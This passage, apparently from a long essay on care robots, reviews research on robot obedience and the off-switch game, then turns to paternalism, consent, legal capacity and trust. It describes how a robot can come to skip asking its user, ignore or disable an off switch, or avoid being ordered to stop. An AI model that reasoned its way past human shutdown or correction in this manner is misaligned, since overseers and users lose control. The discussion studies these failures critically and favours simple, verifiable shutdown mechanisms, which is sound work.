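The person is "noisily rational", which means that she usually orders what is best for her but sometimes slips, and is less likely to slip when more is at stake. Formally,

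probability of ordering an option ∝ exp(value of the option / β)

where β measures how erratic she is. Suppose tea is worth 2 to Ana and coffee 1. If β is 1, she orders tea 73% of the time. If β is 0.25, she orders it 98% of the time, and as β grows, her orders approach a coin toss.

Milli and colleagues then define the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as how much more value, on average, the person gets from what the robot does than she would have gotten from what she ordered. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can only do better than her orders by disobeying some of them.

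Suppose Ana always prefers decaf after dinner but, out of habit, says "coffee" one evening in ten. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Over 100 evenings, an obedient robot brings the right drink 90 times. A robot that has learned her preference brings decaf every evening and is right all 100 times. Its obedience is 90%, because it follows her order on 90 evenings, and its autonomy advantage over the obedient robot is 0.1 per evening.

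The best possible robot picks the option with the highest expected value, given every order so far. Obeying the latest order is always one of its options, so on average it can't do worse than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues show that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

As Ana gives more orders, the robot's estimate gets closer to her true preferences. The robot then chooses the best option whatever she says, so it follows her order only when she happens to order that option. On the 90 evenings when she says "decaf", the robot seems to obey her. But it would have brought decaf even if she had said "coffee", so her order makes no difference. In this respect, she is like the woman whose feeding machine happens to match her pace.

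A more erratic person has more to gain from such a robot in the end, but gains it more slowly because the robot learns less from noisy orders. The model therefore gives the robot the most reason to disobey the people whose orders are least reliable. This seems right for Bruno's tablets. It is more troubling if the robot judges an order unreliable because it doesn't understand the order.

### When the model leaves something out

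Now suppose that Ana meant all ten coffee orders. A friend was visiting on those evenings, and she wanted real coffee so that she could stay up and talk. The clever robot's model includes caffeine and taste but has no feature for visitors, so from the same 90 orders for decaf and 10 for coffee, it again concludes that the ten were slips. This time the obedient robot is right 100 times and the clever one 90 times. The autonomy advantage has gone from +0.1 to −0.1, and the clever robot's errors all fell on the evenings Ana cared about most.

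Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten options per round. A robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct model, but still did better than one that obeyed blindly. Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots' models too many features rather than too few.

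A robot whose model of a person's preferences has too few features disobeys more because it can make sense of fewer orders. Suppose the model includes only whether Ana likes warmth. If she likes it, she is better off with two blankets than one, and if she dislikes it, she is better off with none. One blanket is never the best choice under this model, so the robot never brings exactly one, however often she asks. Milli and colleagues give an abstract version of this example.

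Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing something. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had that been the only order it ever received. With a good model, it should nearly always find that it would have, because some set of preferences will explain almost any single order. If it often finds that it would have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying permanently. In simulations that used the first ten orders for this test, the robot with the test did better than the one without it when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were.

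The test relies on maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. In theory, a robot that uses this method performs worse than the best possible robot, which also uses prior beliefs about what people tend to want. But the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the person's first order, and its choices don't change if the designers misjudge how erratic she is. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property, which is a good reason not to build it.

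The test would catch the blankets but miss the coffee, because each of Ana's coffee orders makes sense by itself. One suggests that she likes caffeine, another that she doesn't. The robot makes the mistake only when it combines the orders and dismisses the rarer ones as noise. There is also about a one in three chance that no friend visits in the first ten evenings.

Carey (2017) describes a worse case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models in which a robot works with a person while learning what she wants. Suppose the software gives two different actions, such as "stop" and "slow down", the same label and always performs the second. When Ana says "stop", the software records a request for the action with that label, as it predicted. The robot passes the test and from then on slows down whenever she tells it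 to stop.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The advice is sensible, but the examples make it hard to tell when that change should happen, because a robot that predicts its user's orders well may either understand her or have a model too crude to reveal its errors.

### The off-switch game

When the robot is wrong, the order that matters most is the order to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game in which a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person. It can act at once without consulting her, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off has a value of 0. The robot's only aim is to produce value for her.

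Suppose a robot is about to lift Ana out of bed. The lift is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 it is worth −20, perhaps because her hip hurts in a way no camera can detect. She knows how her hip feels, but with probability e she makes the wrong choice, either stopping a good lift or allowing a bad one.

If the robot lifts her at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

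If the robot waits, a good lift goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the expected value is 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

If the robot waits for Ana's decision, the expected value is 8 − 12e, where e is the probability that she errs. If it acts without waiting, the expected value is 4, so the robot defers only if e is below one third. If Ana never errs, waiting doubles the expected value from 4 to 8, because she stops every bad lift and no good ones.

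The limit changes as the robot becomes more confident that the lift is good:

| Probability that the lift is good | Value of lifting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits only if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2e | 4% |
| 0.998 | 9.94 | 9.98 − 10.02e | 0.4% |

At a confidence of 0.98, asking Ana is no longer worthwhile if the microphone mishears just one answer in twenty. Nothing about Ana changes between the rows. A robot that grew more confident after many successful lifts would stop asking her, and by its own figures it would be right each time.

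Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If the person never errs, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of her preferences, it has a reason to wait only for a person who never errs. When its beliefs follow a bell curve, the incentive to wait is

σ² × (how closely her decision tracks the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

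where μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and σ² measures its uncertainty. The incentive shrinks as the uncertainty does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, so the trade-off doesn't depend on the bell curve.

The robot's confidence also has to be justified. Suppose it puts the probability of a good lift at 0.98 when the true figure is 0.8, and Ana errs 10% of the time. The robot lifts her without asking, which is actually worth 4, when asking would have been worth 6.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. But designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure, because a robot with no idea what Ana wants has no grounds for proposing a lift.

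A mistaken estimate of e causes similar harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. They correctly add that this argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, but a robot applies it to anyone its software classes as unreliable. Suppose Ana errs 5% of the time, but the designers assumed 40%, a figure taken from care home residents, many of whom have dementia. At a probability of 0.8, the robot calculates that waiting is worth only 3.2, when it is really worth 7.4, and lifts her without asking.

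### Errors the robot can't detect

Carey's main objection is that the robot's uncertainty helps only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. In one of his examples, a robot has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its description of what the person values. An action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her, depending on her preferences. The faulty robot evaluates the −50 as +54, so in 5% of cases it takes the action when it is worth −50. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 she could gain at most.

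Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose to ignore it. The faulty robot calculates that continuing is better than stopping no matter what she prefers, so her order gives it no reason to stop. But if the designers hard-code the robot to stop when she tells it to, she can get an average value of 0.9. Even this fails if the robot can avoid situations where she can give the order.

A defender of the off-switch game could reply that this robot was not uncertain enough and should have allowed for a reversed sign. Carey answers that the designers would then have to make it uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He proposes a small, simple shutdown module, ideally with code that engineers can verify, that works even if the rest of the software is badly wrong. Carey seems to have the stronger argument, since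 a stop button, like the hardware emergency stop, is mainly for when the software has gone wrong.

A robot with perfect software may also have reasons not to defer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The code is either old or new, and so is the person's operating system, with equal chances. Only the assistant knows which code it has, and only the person knows which system she runs. The payoffs from running the code are:

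| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes only if she has the new system, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The person in this example never makes a mistake, but the assistant bypasses her because old code can cause only a small loss at worst, and she can't tell from the question which code the assistant has.

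Garber and colleagues also prove that a robot that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer to her. This weakens the hope that more capable robots will keep asking. When the robot knows only some of what the person knows, the effects are erratic, and giving her more information can sometimes make the robot defer less. But if the robot can tell Ana everything it has observed, the best policy lets her decide alone. A robot that says "the glass is further right than it looks" goes some way towards this, if there is time to say it.

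The robot can't observe Ana's hip at all, which ought to favour deference. But *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together guarantee that a preference-learning robot shuts down when it should, including that the robot knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks it to shut down needlessly. Neither holds in Ana's bedroom, so this result doesn't guarantee that the robot will stop when she tells it to. It may still stop, since the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary.

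Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions two further assumptions. A robot might not value learning about the person's preferences, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what they actually are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a third weakness. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. A robot with another source might have reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. A robot with a year of recordings from someone's home has many such sources.

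Most of this is theory. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits a system called AssistanceZero with the first scalable method for solving such games. The system's developers demonstrated the method in the video game Minecraft. Building with virtual blocks is very different from lifting a person, so it remains uncertain how much these weaknesses matter in practice.

### A right to be obeyed

In all these models, an order counts as evidence about Ana's preferences or her hip, so it carries less weight once the robot has better evidence. But if Ana tells a nurse to let go of her, the nurse lets go without first estimating the probability that Ana is right, though she may argue afterwards. Ana's order gives the nurse a reason to stop even if Ana is mistaken.

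A modeller could try to include this by counting being overruled as a harm. Suppose that lifting Ana without asking harms her by 2, apart from the lift's other effects. In the table row with a probability of 0.98, lifting at once is now worth 7.4 rather than 9.4, so the robot waits whenever e is below 24%, rather than only when it is below 4%. This is an improvement, and according to Milli and colleagues' analysis a good designer should make it, because a robot whose model gives no value to people being obeyed is missing something most people care about.

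However, a large enough benefit can still outweigh how much Ana minds being lifted without being asked. If a good lift is worth 100 instead of 10, the limit falls back to about 2%, and the robot again lifts her without asking. The robot also has to estimate how much she minds from her behaviour, so a user who rarely complains would seem not to mind. If Ana has a right to be obeyed, she doesn't have to prove how much she minds.

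The robot may also have no correct value to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes being unsure which utility function a person has from being unsure whether she has one. Ana cares about sleeping well and about drinking whisky with an old friend, and may have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. If she has none, a robot that keeps refining its estimate of that rate will grow more confident about something that doesn't exist, and so defer to her less.

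Some recent proposals therefore rank obedience above a robot's other goals instead of weighing it against them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that machines should represent preferences as incomplete and give shutdown commands strict priority over every other task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks deference above the task, so no benefit from the task can outweigh it. It also shows that responding to human control and benefiting people are logically independent. A robot could obey Ana without doing her any good, or do her good while ignoring her orders. If so, evidence that a robot benefits its users can't show that it obeys them.

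Giving every order strict priority would bring back blind obedience, and a guide dog told to go forward would lead its handler into traffic. So strict priority can cover only some orders. "Stop" is the best candidate, because a robot that refuses to stop goes on doing something to its user's body. By contrast, a handler whose dog refuses to go forward is still on the kerb, where she can wait or ask a passer-by.

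Obeying a mistaken "stop" also loses less than the off-switch game suggests. The game has a single round, so when Ana wrongly stops a good lift, the full 10 points are lost. In real life she can ask again a minute later. If the delay loses 1 point instead of 10, a robot that is 98% sure should wait as long as e is below 29%, even if Ana has no right to be obeyed. In such cases, a right to be obeyed would require little that the robot's own calculation doesn't already favor.

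Orders to do something need a different rule, because the robot may know a fact that the user doesn't. In the passport case, as with the oncoming car, Chen would withdraw the order on learning what the robot knows, so the robot should hold back and tell Chen. In the case of the bank letter, the robot has no such fact, but it can ask once whether Chen is sure. If Chen says yes, keeping the letter would override Chen's decision for Chen's own good, and none of these models includes the moral argument needed to justify that.

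If Bruno says "stop" while the robot is steadying him on the stairs, letting go would be the most literal way to obey, but also the most dangerous. He almost certainly means that he wants to stand still, and the robot can stop moving while still holding his hand. But if he then pulls his hand away, holding on can no longer be justified as what he intended.

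## Overriding a person for their own good

If the robot keeps hold of Bruno on the stairs after he has pulled his hand away, the remaining defence is that holding on is good for him. Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism.

Gerald Dworkin's entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* defines paternalism as interfering with another's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes this will benefit them. With a robot, the belief may belong to the engineer or relative who set its rules. Keeping Bruno indoors so that his neighbours can sleep isn't paternalism, because it isn't meant to benefit him. The definition also excludes robots that could interfere but never do, though these may still wrong their users in another way.

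### Soft and hard paternalism

Suppose Ana orders whisky without knowing that her new tablets react badly with alcohol. A robot that withholds the drink is practising soft paternalism, which means interfering with a choice only when it is uninformed or isn't truly the person's own, for example because they are confused or under pressure. John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill thought a passer-by could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

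If Ana knows about the tablets and still wants the whisky, a robot that refuses her is practising hard paternalism, because her choice is informed and voluntary. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg rejects hard paternalism but accepts soft paternalism, which he hardly regards as paternalism. He also allows brief interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary, and he wants better evidence of voluntariness when the harm would be serious or permanent.

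For a soft paternalist, knowing more than Ana gives a robot less reason to override her than it might seem, because the robot can tell her what it knows, as with Chen's passport. Once she understands, there is no reason left to interfere. The exceptions are when there is no time to tell her or she can't take the information in.

Soft paternalism can also become hard paternalism without anyone admitting it. If the software treats every unwise choice as a sign of confusion, it will never count anyone who disagrees with it as having chosen freely.

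### Six ways to interfere

A robot that wants to keep Ana from her whisky, or Bruno from the front door, has several means:

- forcing, which moves or holds the person's body
- blocking, which locks the door or takes the bottle away
- withholding help, such as refusing to pour
- reporting, which tells a relative, nurse or call centre
- nagging, which repeats a request until the person gives in
- steering, which changes how the options look, for example by offering water first

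How serious each way of overriding a person is depends on the user. If the robot won't pour Chen a whisky, Chen can still pour one. Ana can't, so the same refusal prevents her from having the drink. The wider the gap between the robot's abilities and the user's, the more the robot can constrain the user by doing nothing.

### Does knowing better give the robot authority?

The argument for letting a capable robot override its user is short:

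1. The robot predicts better than the user what will harm the user.
2. Preventing harm is good.
3. So the robot may decide.

The claim about prediction is true of some harms and some users. But Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, doubt that a robot could reliably tell which activities are dangerous. They accept that it would be hard to object to a robot that stops someone from walking into traffic, but they also imagine one that takes doughnuts from a child to prevent obesity, or a bottle of alcohol from an older woman in case she gets drunk and falls. Programmers can't list every danger in advance, and a robot may miss what people intend, whereas a human carer who sees a child piling up blocks under a window can guess that he wants to reach the handle.

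Software has become much better at interpreting scenes since 2012, which weakens this objection, but the doughnut example still applies. A robot could identify the doughnut perfectly and predict the child's weight at 30, but one doughnut would make almost no difference to that weight, and it might be the child's birthday.

The child's parents ordinarily decide when to say no to him, and they can make exceptions. A robot that enforces their limit of one doughnut is carrying out their rule, but a robot that sets the limit itself has taken over their role without anyone's permission. The older woman has no parents in charge of her, so overriding her is even harder to defend.

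Preventing harm may not be worth what the person has to give up, even though preventing harm seems undeniably good. Suppose the software predicts that Ana has an 80% chance of a bad night if she drinks whisky with her friend and a 20% chance if she doesn't, and Ana believes both figures. If she values the drink at 5 and a bad night at −6, drinking has the higher expected value, at 5 − 0.8 × 6 = 0.2 against −0.2 × 6 = −1.2. If she values a bad night at −10, drinking has the lower expected value, at −3 against −2. Better predictions wouldn't settle which value is right, and Ana can judge better than the software how much she minds a bad night.

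Even if the robot were right about the prediction and the ranking, it wouldn't follow that it may override the person. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "this person knows best" to "this person may rule" the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he uses it to argue against government by the wise. He grants that some people know better than others what a country should do, but denies that this alone entitles them to be obeyed. Similarly, a dietitian knows more about nutrition than most of her neighbours, but she may not remove the doughnuts from their kitchens.

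A defender of the robot could rightly reply that nobody needs authority to pull a stranger off a railway line, and this will matter when Bruno falls. But permission to help once in an emergency is much narrower than permission to make someone's decisions for them. Expertise alone doesn't give the robot that authority. Something more is needed, such as the user's consent, or both a finding that the user can't make the decision and a fair procedure for choosing who makes it instead.

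### Autonomy before safety

Sorell and Draper wrote their ethical framework for Care-O-bot as part of the European project ACCOMPANY. They ask designers to promote six values: autonomy, safety, independence, privacy, social connectedness and "enablement", or access to the means of carrying out one's choices.

When autonomy conflicts with other values, even safety, it should normally take priority. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walker, the robot shouldn't interfere, because nobody would interfere with a younger adult who made that choice. Sorell and Draper suggest letting her switch off the robot's prompts about the walker. They concede that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be at 90, but they still want a high threshold for interfering, because a cautious enough safety regime could leave an older person with no autonomy.

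Above the threshold, Sorell and Draper put safety ahead of autonomy. The usual test case is a user who orders the robot to drop them from a balcony. Sorell and Draper think the robot should refuse even if the request is competent, because it normally couldn't tell whether it was. This is a soft paternalist reason, and it would no longer apply if robots could tell. But they also write that a threat to life or physical well-being can outweigh autonomy, which permits some hard paternalism. How much it permits depends on the threshold, which they don't define precisely.

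The project then asked people who might use such a robot or work alongside one about the conflicts. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers, such as relatives, and 38 professional carers (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*).

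The groups discussed four invented users, all mentally able. Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ignores the robot's suggestions to walk, but tells her nurse that she is moving more. Frank, 89, has one friend with whom he talks about fishing, and his daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online forum. Nina, 70, is rude to her daughter and carers, so the robot withholds help until she says please. Louis, 75, falls about once a week and doesn't want his family told. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he once lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection.

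Participants looked for compromises first. Many thought Frank should try the forum and drop it if he disliked it, and one suggested opening it on his screen and pretending it was an accident. When no compromise was possible, the older people tended to side with the user. Informal carers tried persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in, while professional carers were less willing to do so.

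They also distinguished between ways of interfering. Reminders to take tablets were uncontroversial. Nagging worried them because a machine that never tires could wear a person down until she complied. Withholding help worried them too, because Marie might become dehydrated if the robot would not fetch her water and she would not fetch it herself. Many thought persuading people was a job for humans.

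The groups generally favoured autonomy, but in Louis's case the predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall, even against his wishes. He could have some time to get up first (one carer proposed ten minutes in the same spot) and could perhaps choose whom it called, but he shouldn't be able to turn the alert off completely.

This is evidence against putting autonomy first in all cases. But the participants were overriding Louis's wishes about reporting after he had fallen and failed to get up, not endorsing a robot that would keep him in his chair. Some objected even to a robot making a patient do painful exercises as part of treatment.

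The study also provides only weak support for the framework as a whole. The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts between their own six values, and Draper and Sorell acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. The researchers didn't count how many people held each view. Because none of the invented users had dementia, the findings have little bearing on Bruno's case.

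### Limiting autonomy now to protect it later

Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, take a more protective view of the same focus groups, concluding that limiting older people's autonomy in the short term can be justified if it protects their autonomy in the longer term. They give little argument for this, but one is easy to supply. If Louis breaks his hip, he may lose his home and most of the choices that go with it. Using a walking frame for two weeks after an illness would be a small restriction by comparison, and he would have more freedom over the next five years.

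Almost any danger to health also threatens future autonomy, so restricting people to protect their future autonomy could rule out whisky, ladders and stairs. A series of short restrictions could last for the rest of Louis's life, because the risk that justified the frame this fortnight will still be there next month and will be greater when he is 80. Sitting safely in a chair also weakens his legs, which reduces the freedom that the restriction was meant to save.

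More fundamentally, the argument treats autonomy as a quantity that someone else may manage for Louis. People often risk their future freedom for something they care about, as mountaineers do, and deciding whether to take that risk is part of running one's own life. Jenkins and Draper's principle is most plausible when the loss is likely, serious and permanent, the restriction has a fixed end, and nothing gentler would work. Even then, if Louis understands the risk and refuses the frame, imposing it is hard paternalism.

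Jenkins and Draper argue more convincingly that a carer's interest in avoiding a user's gambling debts can outweigh the user's interest in playing poker. Louis's daughters-in-law nursed him through his infection, and his gambling could leave the family with debts. This argument isn't paternalistic, because it concerns harm to other people, and it needs its own evidence. Some participants suspected that the family was mostly worried about its inheritance. Having a robot block poker "for his own good" on the family's instructions hides the question of whether the family is protecting its own interests.

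### Capacity and support

Soft paternalism requires some way to tell whether a person can make a decision, and many legal systems use the idea of decision-making capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so Bruno may lack capacity to manage his tablets at six in the evening but have it at ten in the morning.

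The Act presumes that adults have capacity and requires others to take all practicable steps to help them decide before concluding that they can't. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show incapacity. A robot that inferred incapacity from Ana's taste for whisky would therefore apply the wrong test. If Bruno does lack capacity, whoever decides for him must act in his best interests and consider less restrictive options.

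The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) shifts the emphasis from testing people to supporting them. Article 12 says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges states to provide the support people need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further, arguing that states should replace systems in which others decide for a disabled person with supported decision-making, and that a lack of mental capacity should never be grounds for removing legal capacity. If nobody can find out what a person wants, even after real efforts, the committee says decisions should be based on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of a judgement about their best interests.

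Critics object that some people, such as those in a severe delirium, can't form a view on the decision at all, so somebody else is in effect deciding, whatever the law calls it. The objection seems right about these extreme cases, but a great many other people could decide with help, and a robot with a better memory than theirs could be unusually useful to them. It can explain a choice as often as Bruno likes, wait for his best hour of the day, and read his answer back to him. It can also help him decide by reminding him of what has happened, like the robots Draper and Sorell mention that show users pictures of when they last ate or took their tablets.

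However, the robot's support can become steering if it always mentions the same option first or keeps explaining until Bruno agrees. The robot can record that Bruno seemed confused, but a person who can meet him should decide whether he lacks capacity, because that finding can take away his say over his own life. Bruno, or someone on his side, should be able to challenge the decision.

### Tablets, an open door and a steak

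Ana refuses an evening tablet because it makes her drowsy. She knows what will happen without it, so the robot should accept her refusal. Sorell and Draper would have sensors tell the user, rather than a remote carer, about a missed tablet and leave her free to take it or not. In the later paper, Draper and Sorell suggest that the robot should raise an alarm if missed doses become dangerous. That is a sensible default for someone who hasn't considered the question, but Ana has, and she should be able to turn the alarm off, as should Chen.

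Bruno refuses his tablet because he thinks he has already taken it. This is a mistake of fact, so the robot can show him the full compartment in the pillbox. Draper and Sorell point out that a simple alarm might prompt him to take a second dose, whereas a robot that monitors him can stay quiet unless he forgets, which gives him the chance to remember for himself. If he looks at the pillbox and still says no, the robot should call a person. Hiding the tablet in his yoghurt would medicate him against his will, and he wouldn't know there was anything to object to.

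*Granny and the robots*, another paper by the Sharkeys, describes a smart home that engineers built for a man with dementia after studying his habits and consulting his daughter and care staff. When he went near the front door at night, the system played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, it alerted staff in the building. When he got up, it also lit the toilet and prompted him to use it. His sleep and continence improved, but this was only one man in a carefully adapted flat.

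The system first steers the person and then makes a report, but it never locks the door. A robot could do the same, and could first ask Bruno where he is going, since he may only want some air. Using the daughter's voice is more troubling, because he may think she is in the room. If Bruno would be in immediate danger outside, say because it is freezing and he is in pyjamas, the robot could reasonably delay him until a person arrives. Locking him in every night would be harder to justify. The Sharkeys warn that this could amount to imprisonment without trial, and note that legal procedures already exist for restricting a person's liberty. If Ana wants to go out in her wheelchair at three in the morning, the robot should open the door.

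Suppose that Ana's swallowing has weakened and a therapist has advised puréed food, but she wants steak on Fridays, when her friends come. She understands that she might choke. Since she can't feed herself, she can't eat the steak if the robot refuses to help. Some of the focus group participants accepted a robot that wouldn't open gambling sites, on the grounds that Louis had other ways to gamble. By that reasoning, refusing Ana is much worse, unless her friends are willing to feed her.

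But the robot would also be putting the steak into her mouth, and a manufacturer may have reasons of its own not to build a machine that does this. In that case, the manufacturer should tell her before she buys the robot, while she can still choose another. It would be better for the robot to cut the steak into small pieces and feed her only when somebody who can clear her airway is in the room. This lowers the risk and lets her decide whether to eat the steak.

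If Bruno has the same condition, it matters whether he knows about it. The robot can remind him, and a person may have to check whether he understands. With Chen, who is about to eat some old oysters, one warning is enough.

### When there is no time to ask

In all these cases the robot can talk to the user before it acts, but a fall leaves no time to ask a question and get an answer. If Bruno trips at the top of the stairs, the robot has to grab him at once or let him fall.

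Grabbing him is easy to defend if he really is falling, and a passer-by would do the same without asking. Like the man on the bridge, he doesn't want to fall. He hasn't refused help, so the robot isn't overriding any decision he has made.

The difficulty is that the robot must act on a prediction. Suppose Bruno makes 100 movements a day that could go wrong, and one in 1,000 would end in a fall. The robot predicts 95% of falls and mistakes 1% of safe movements for falls. Over ten days, he makes 1,000 of these movements, one of which would end in a fall. The robot would probably prevent that fall, but it would also grab him about ten times when he was bending down or turning quickly. So roughly ten out of eleven grabs would be unnecessary, although the robot classifies about 99% of his movements correctly. Each grab could bruise or frighten him, or make him lose his balance.

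The robot could wait until it is surer, but then it would catch fewer falls. How many needless grabs are worth one prevented fall again depends on what Bruno minds, which he can't say while he is falling but can say beforehand.

Several focus group participants thought that a user who accepts a robot also accepts an agreement about what it will do. Draper and Sorell develop this into a process in which the provider explains what the robot can do, asks which functions the user wants, tells them how to refuse or withdraw, and lets them live with it for a trial period. Before agreeing to be grabbed, Bruno would need to know roughly how often the robot will grab him by mistake and how it feels. He could agree to an arm around the waist but not a grip on the wrist, or to being caught on the stairs but not in the kitchen. Ana might agree to a robot catching her if she slides out of her wheelchair.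 Chen, who climbs ladders, might refuse to be grabbed at all, and the robot should then not do it.

The value of this kind of consent depends on what alternatives the person has. One participant stressed that she was assuming nobody had told Marie to take the robot or go into care. Draper and colleagues hold that users must be able to withdraw their consent, but that a provider may then reasonably take the robot away, along with functions they value. That may be fair for an exercise programme, but if someone depends on the robot to eat, the risk of losing it would make it almost impossible for her to refuse to let it grab her. The provider should therefore let her turn off one function and keep the rest.

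A broad agreement is also easy to abuse. "Keep me safe" could be used to justify stopping someone from eating doughnuts, drinking whisky or leaving the house. Consent to being caught in a fall covers only that particular danger and ends seconds later, when the danger has passed.

If Bruno agreed in the spring that the robot could hold his hand on the stairs, but now pulls it away, his two wishes conflict. Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), argued that the wishes people formed while competent should govern their care after they develop dementia. Rebecca Dresser objected that this can sacrifice the person who exists now to the values of someone he no longer remembers being. The robot can respond to Bruno without settling that dispute. If he is off balance, it can hold him long enough to steady him or lower him onto a step. If he is steady and still wants it to let go, it should let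 go, stay one step below him and call someone.

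## Trust and overtrust in a robot that is usually right

Once Bruno knows that the robot will catch him on the stairs, he may stop holding the banister, even when the robot is charging. A robot can work exactly as designed and still leave its user less safe, because the user expects too much of it.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting a robot carry soup. People usually rely on what they trust, but they can do either without the other. Ana may distrust her robot arm but use it at three in the morning, when nobody else is there. Chen may trust the robot to iron shirts but iron them by hand because setting up the robot takes longer.

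Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Overtrust exceeds the robot's abilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them. They also ask how specific the trust is. Someone may trust a robot about the right amount overall, but too much with tablets and too little with laundry.

### Competence, aims and maker

Lee and See collect older definitions of trust, including two by Bernard Barber. One is the expectation that others will perform their role competently, and the other is the expectation that they will put our interests above their own. With a robot, it helps to split the second into two questions: whether its designers gave it aims that put our interests first, and whether the company that made it puts our interests above its own.

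Suppose Ana's feeding arm hasn't dropped a spoonful in a year. Her insurer, which pays for the arm, asked for software that shortens meals, so the arm offers each bite slightly sooner than she would like. The maker keeps the camera recordings after promising not to. Ana would be right to trust the arm's competence, but she would be wrong to trust that its software is designed to serve her interests or that its maker keeps its promises.

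Her year of clean meals shows only that the arm is competent. To judge the arm's purpose, she would need to know what its designers were trying to achieve and who was paying them. To judge the maker, she would need something like an independent audit of what it does with the recordings, which can reveal a lot about her. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on robots that use language models, warns that such robots can infer a user's habits and relationships from what they observe at home.

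### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would say that Ana can only rely on her robot arm, not trust it. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. Her example was Kant's neighbours, who could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had stayed in bed one day, they would have been late, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. A robot arm has no goodwill towards Ana, so it can't betray her either.

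*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) defines trust in a way that does apply to machines. Under this definition, a person trusts another party when they choose an option whose outcome depends on what that party does, although they could have chosen one that doesn't. They end up better off than with the safe option if the other party does its part, and worse off if it doesn't. They must also believe that the other party will probably do its part. Ana meets these conditions when she lets the robot lift her out of bed instead of waiting for a nurse.

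The broader definition is more useful for predicting what users will do, and the experiments below use "trust" in roughly this sense. Baier's distinction is better for working out who has wronged Ana. If the arm hurries her meals, the insurer and the maker have let her down, and the arm has only done what they set it to do.

*Pediatric Robotics and Ethics* (Borenstein, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes research in which well-timed apologies and promises persuaded people to trust a robot again after it had made mistakes. The apologies were messages on a computer screen and did not reflect any actual regret.

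### Why reliability makes calibration harder

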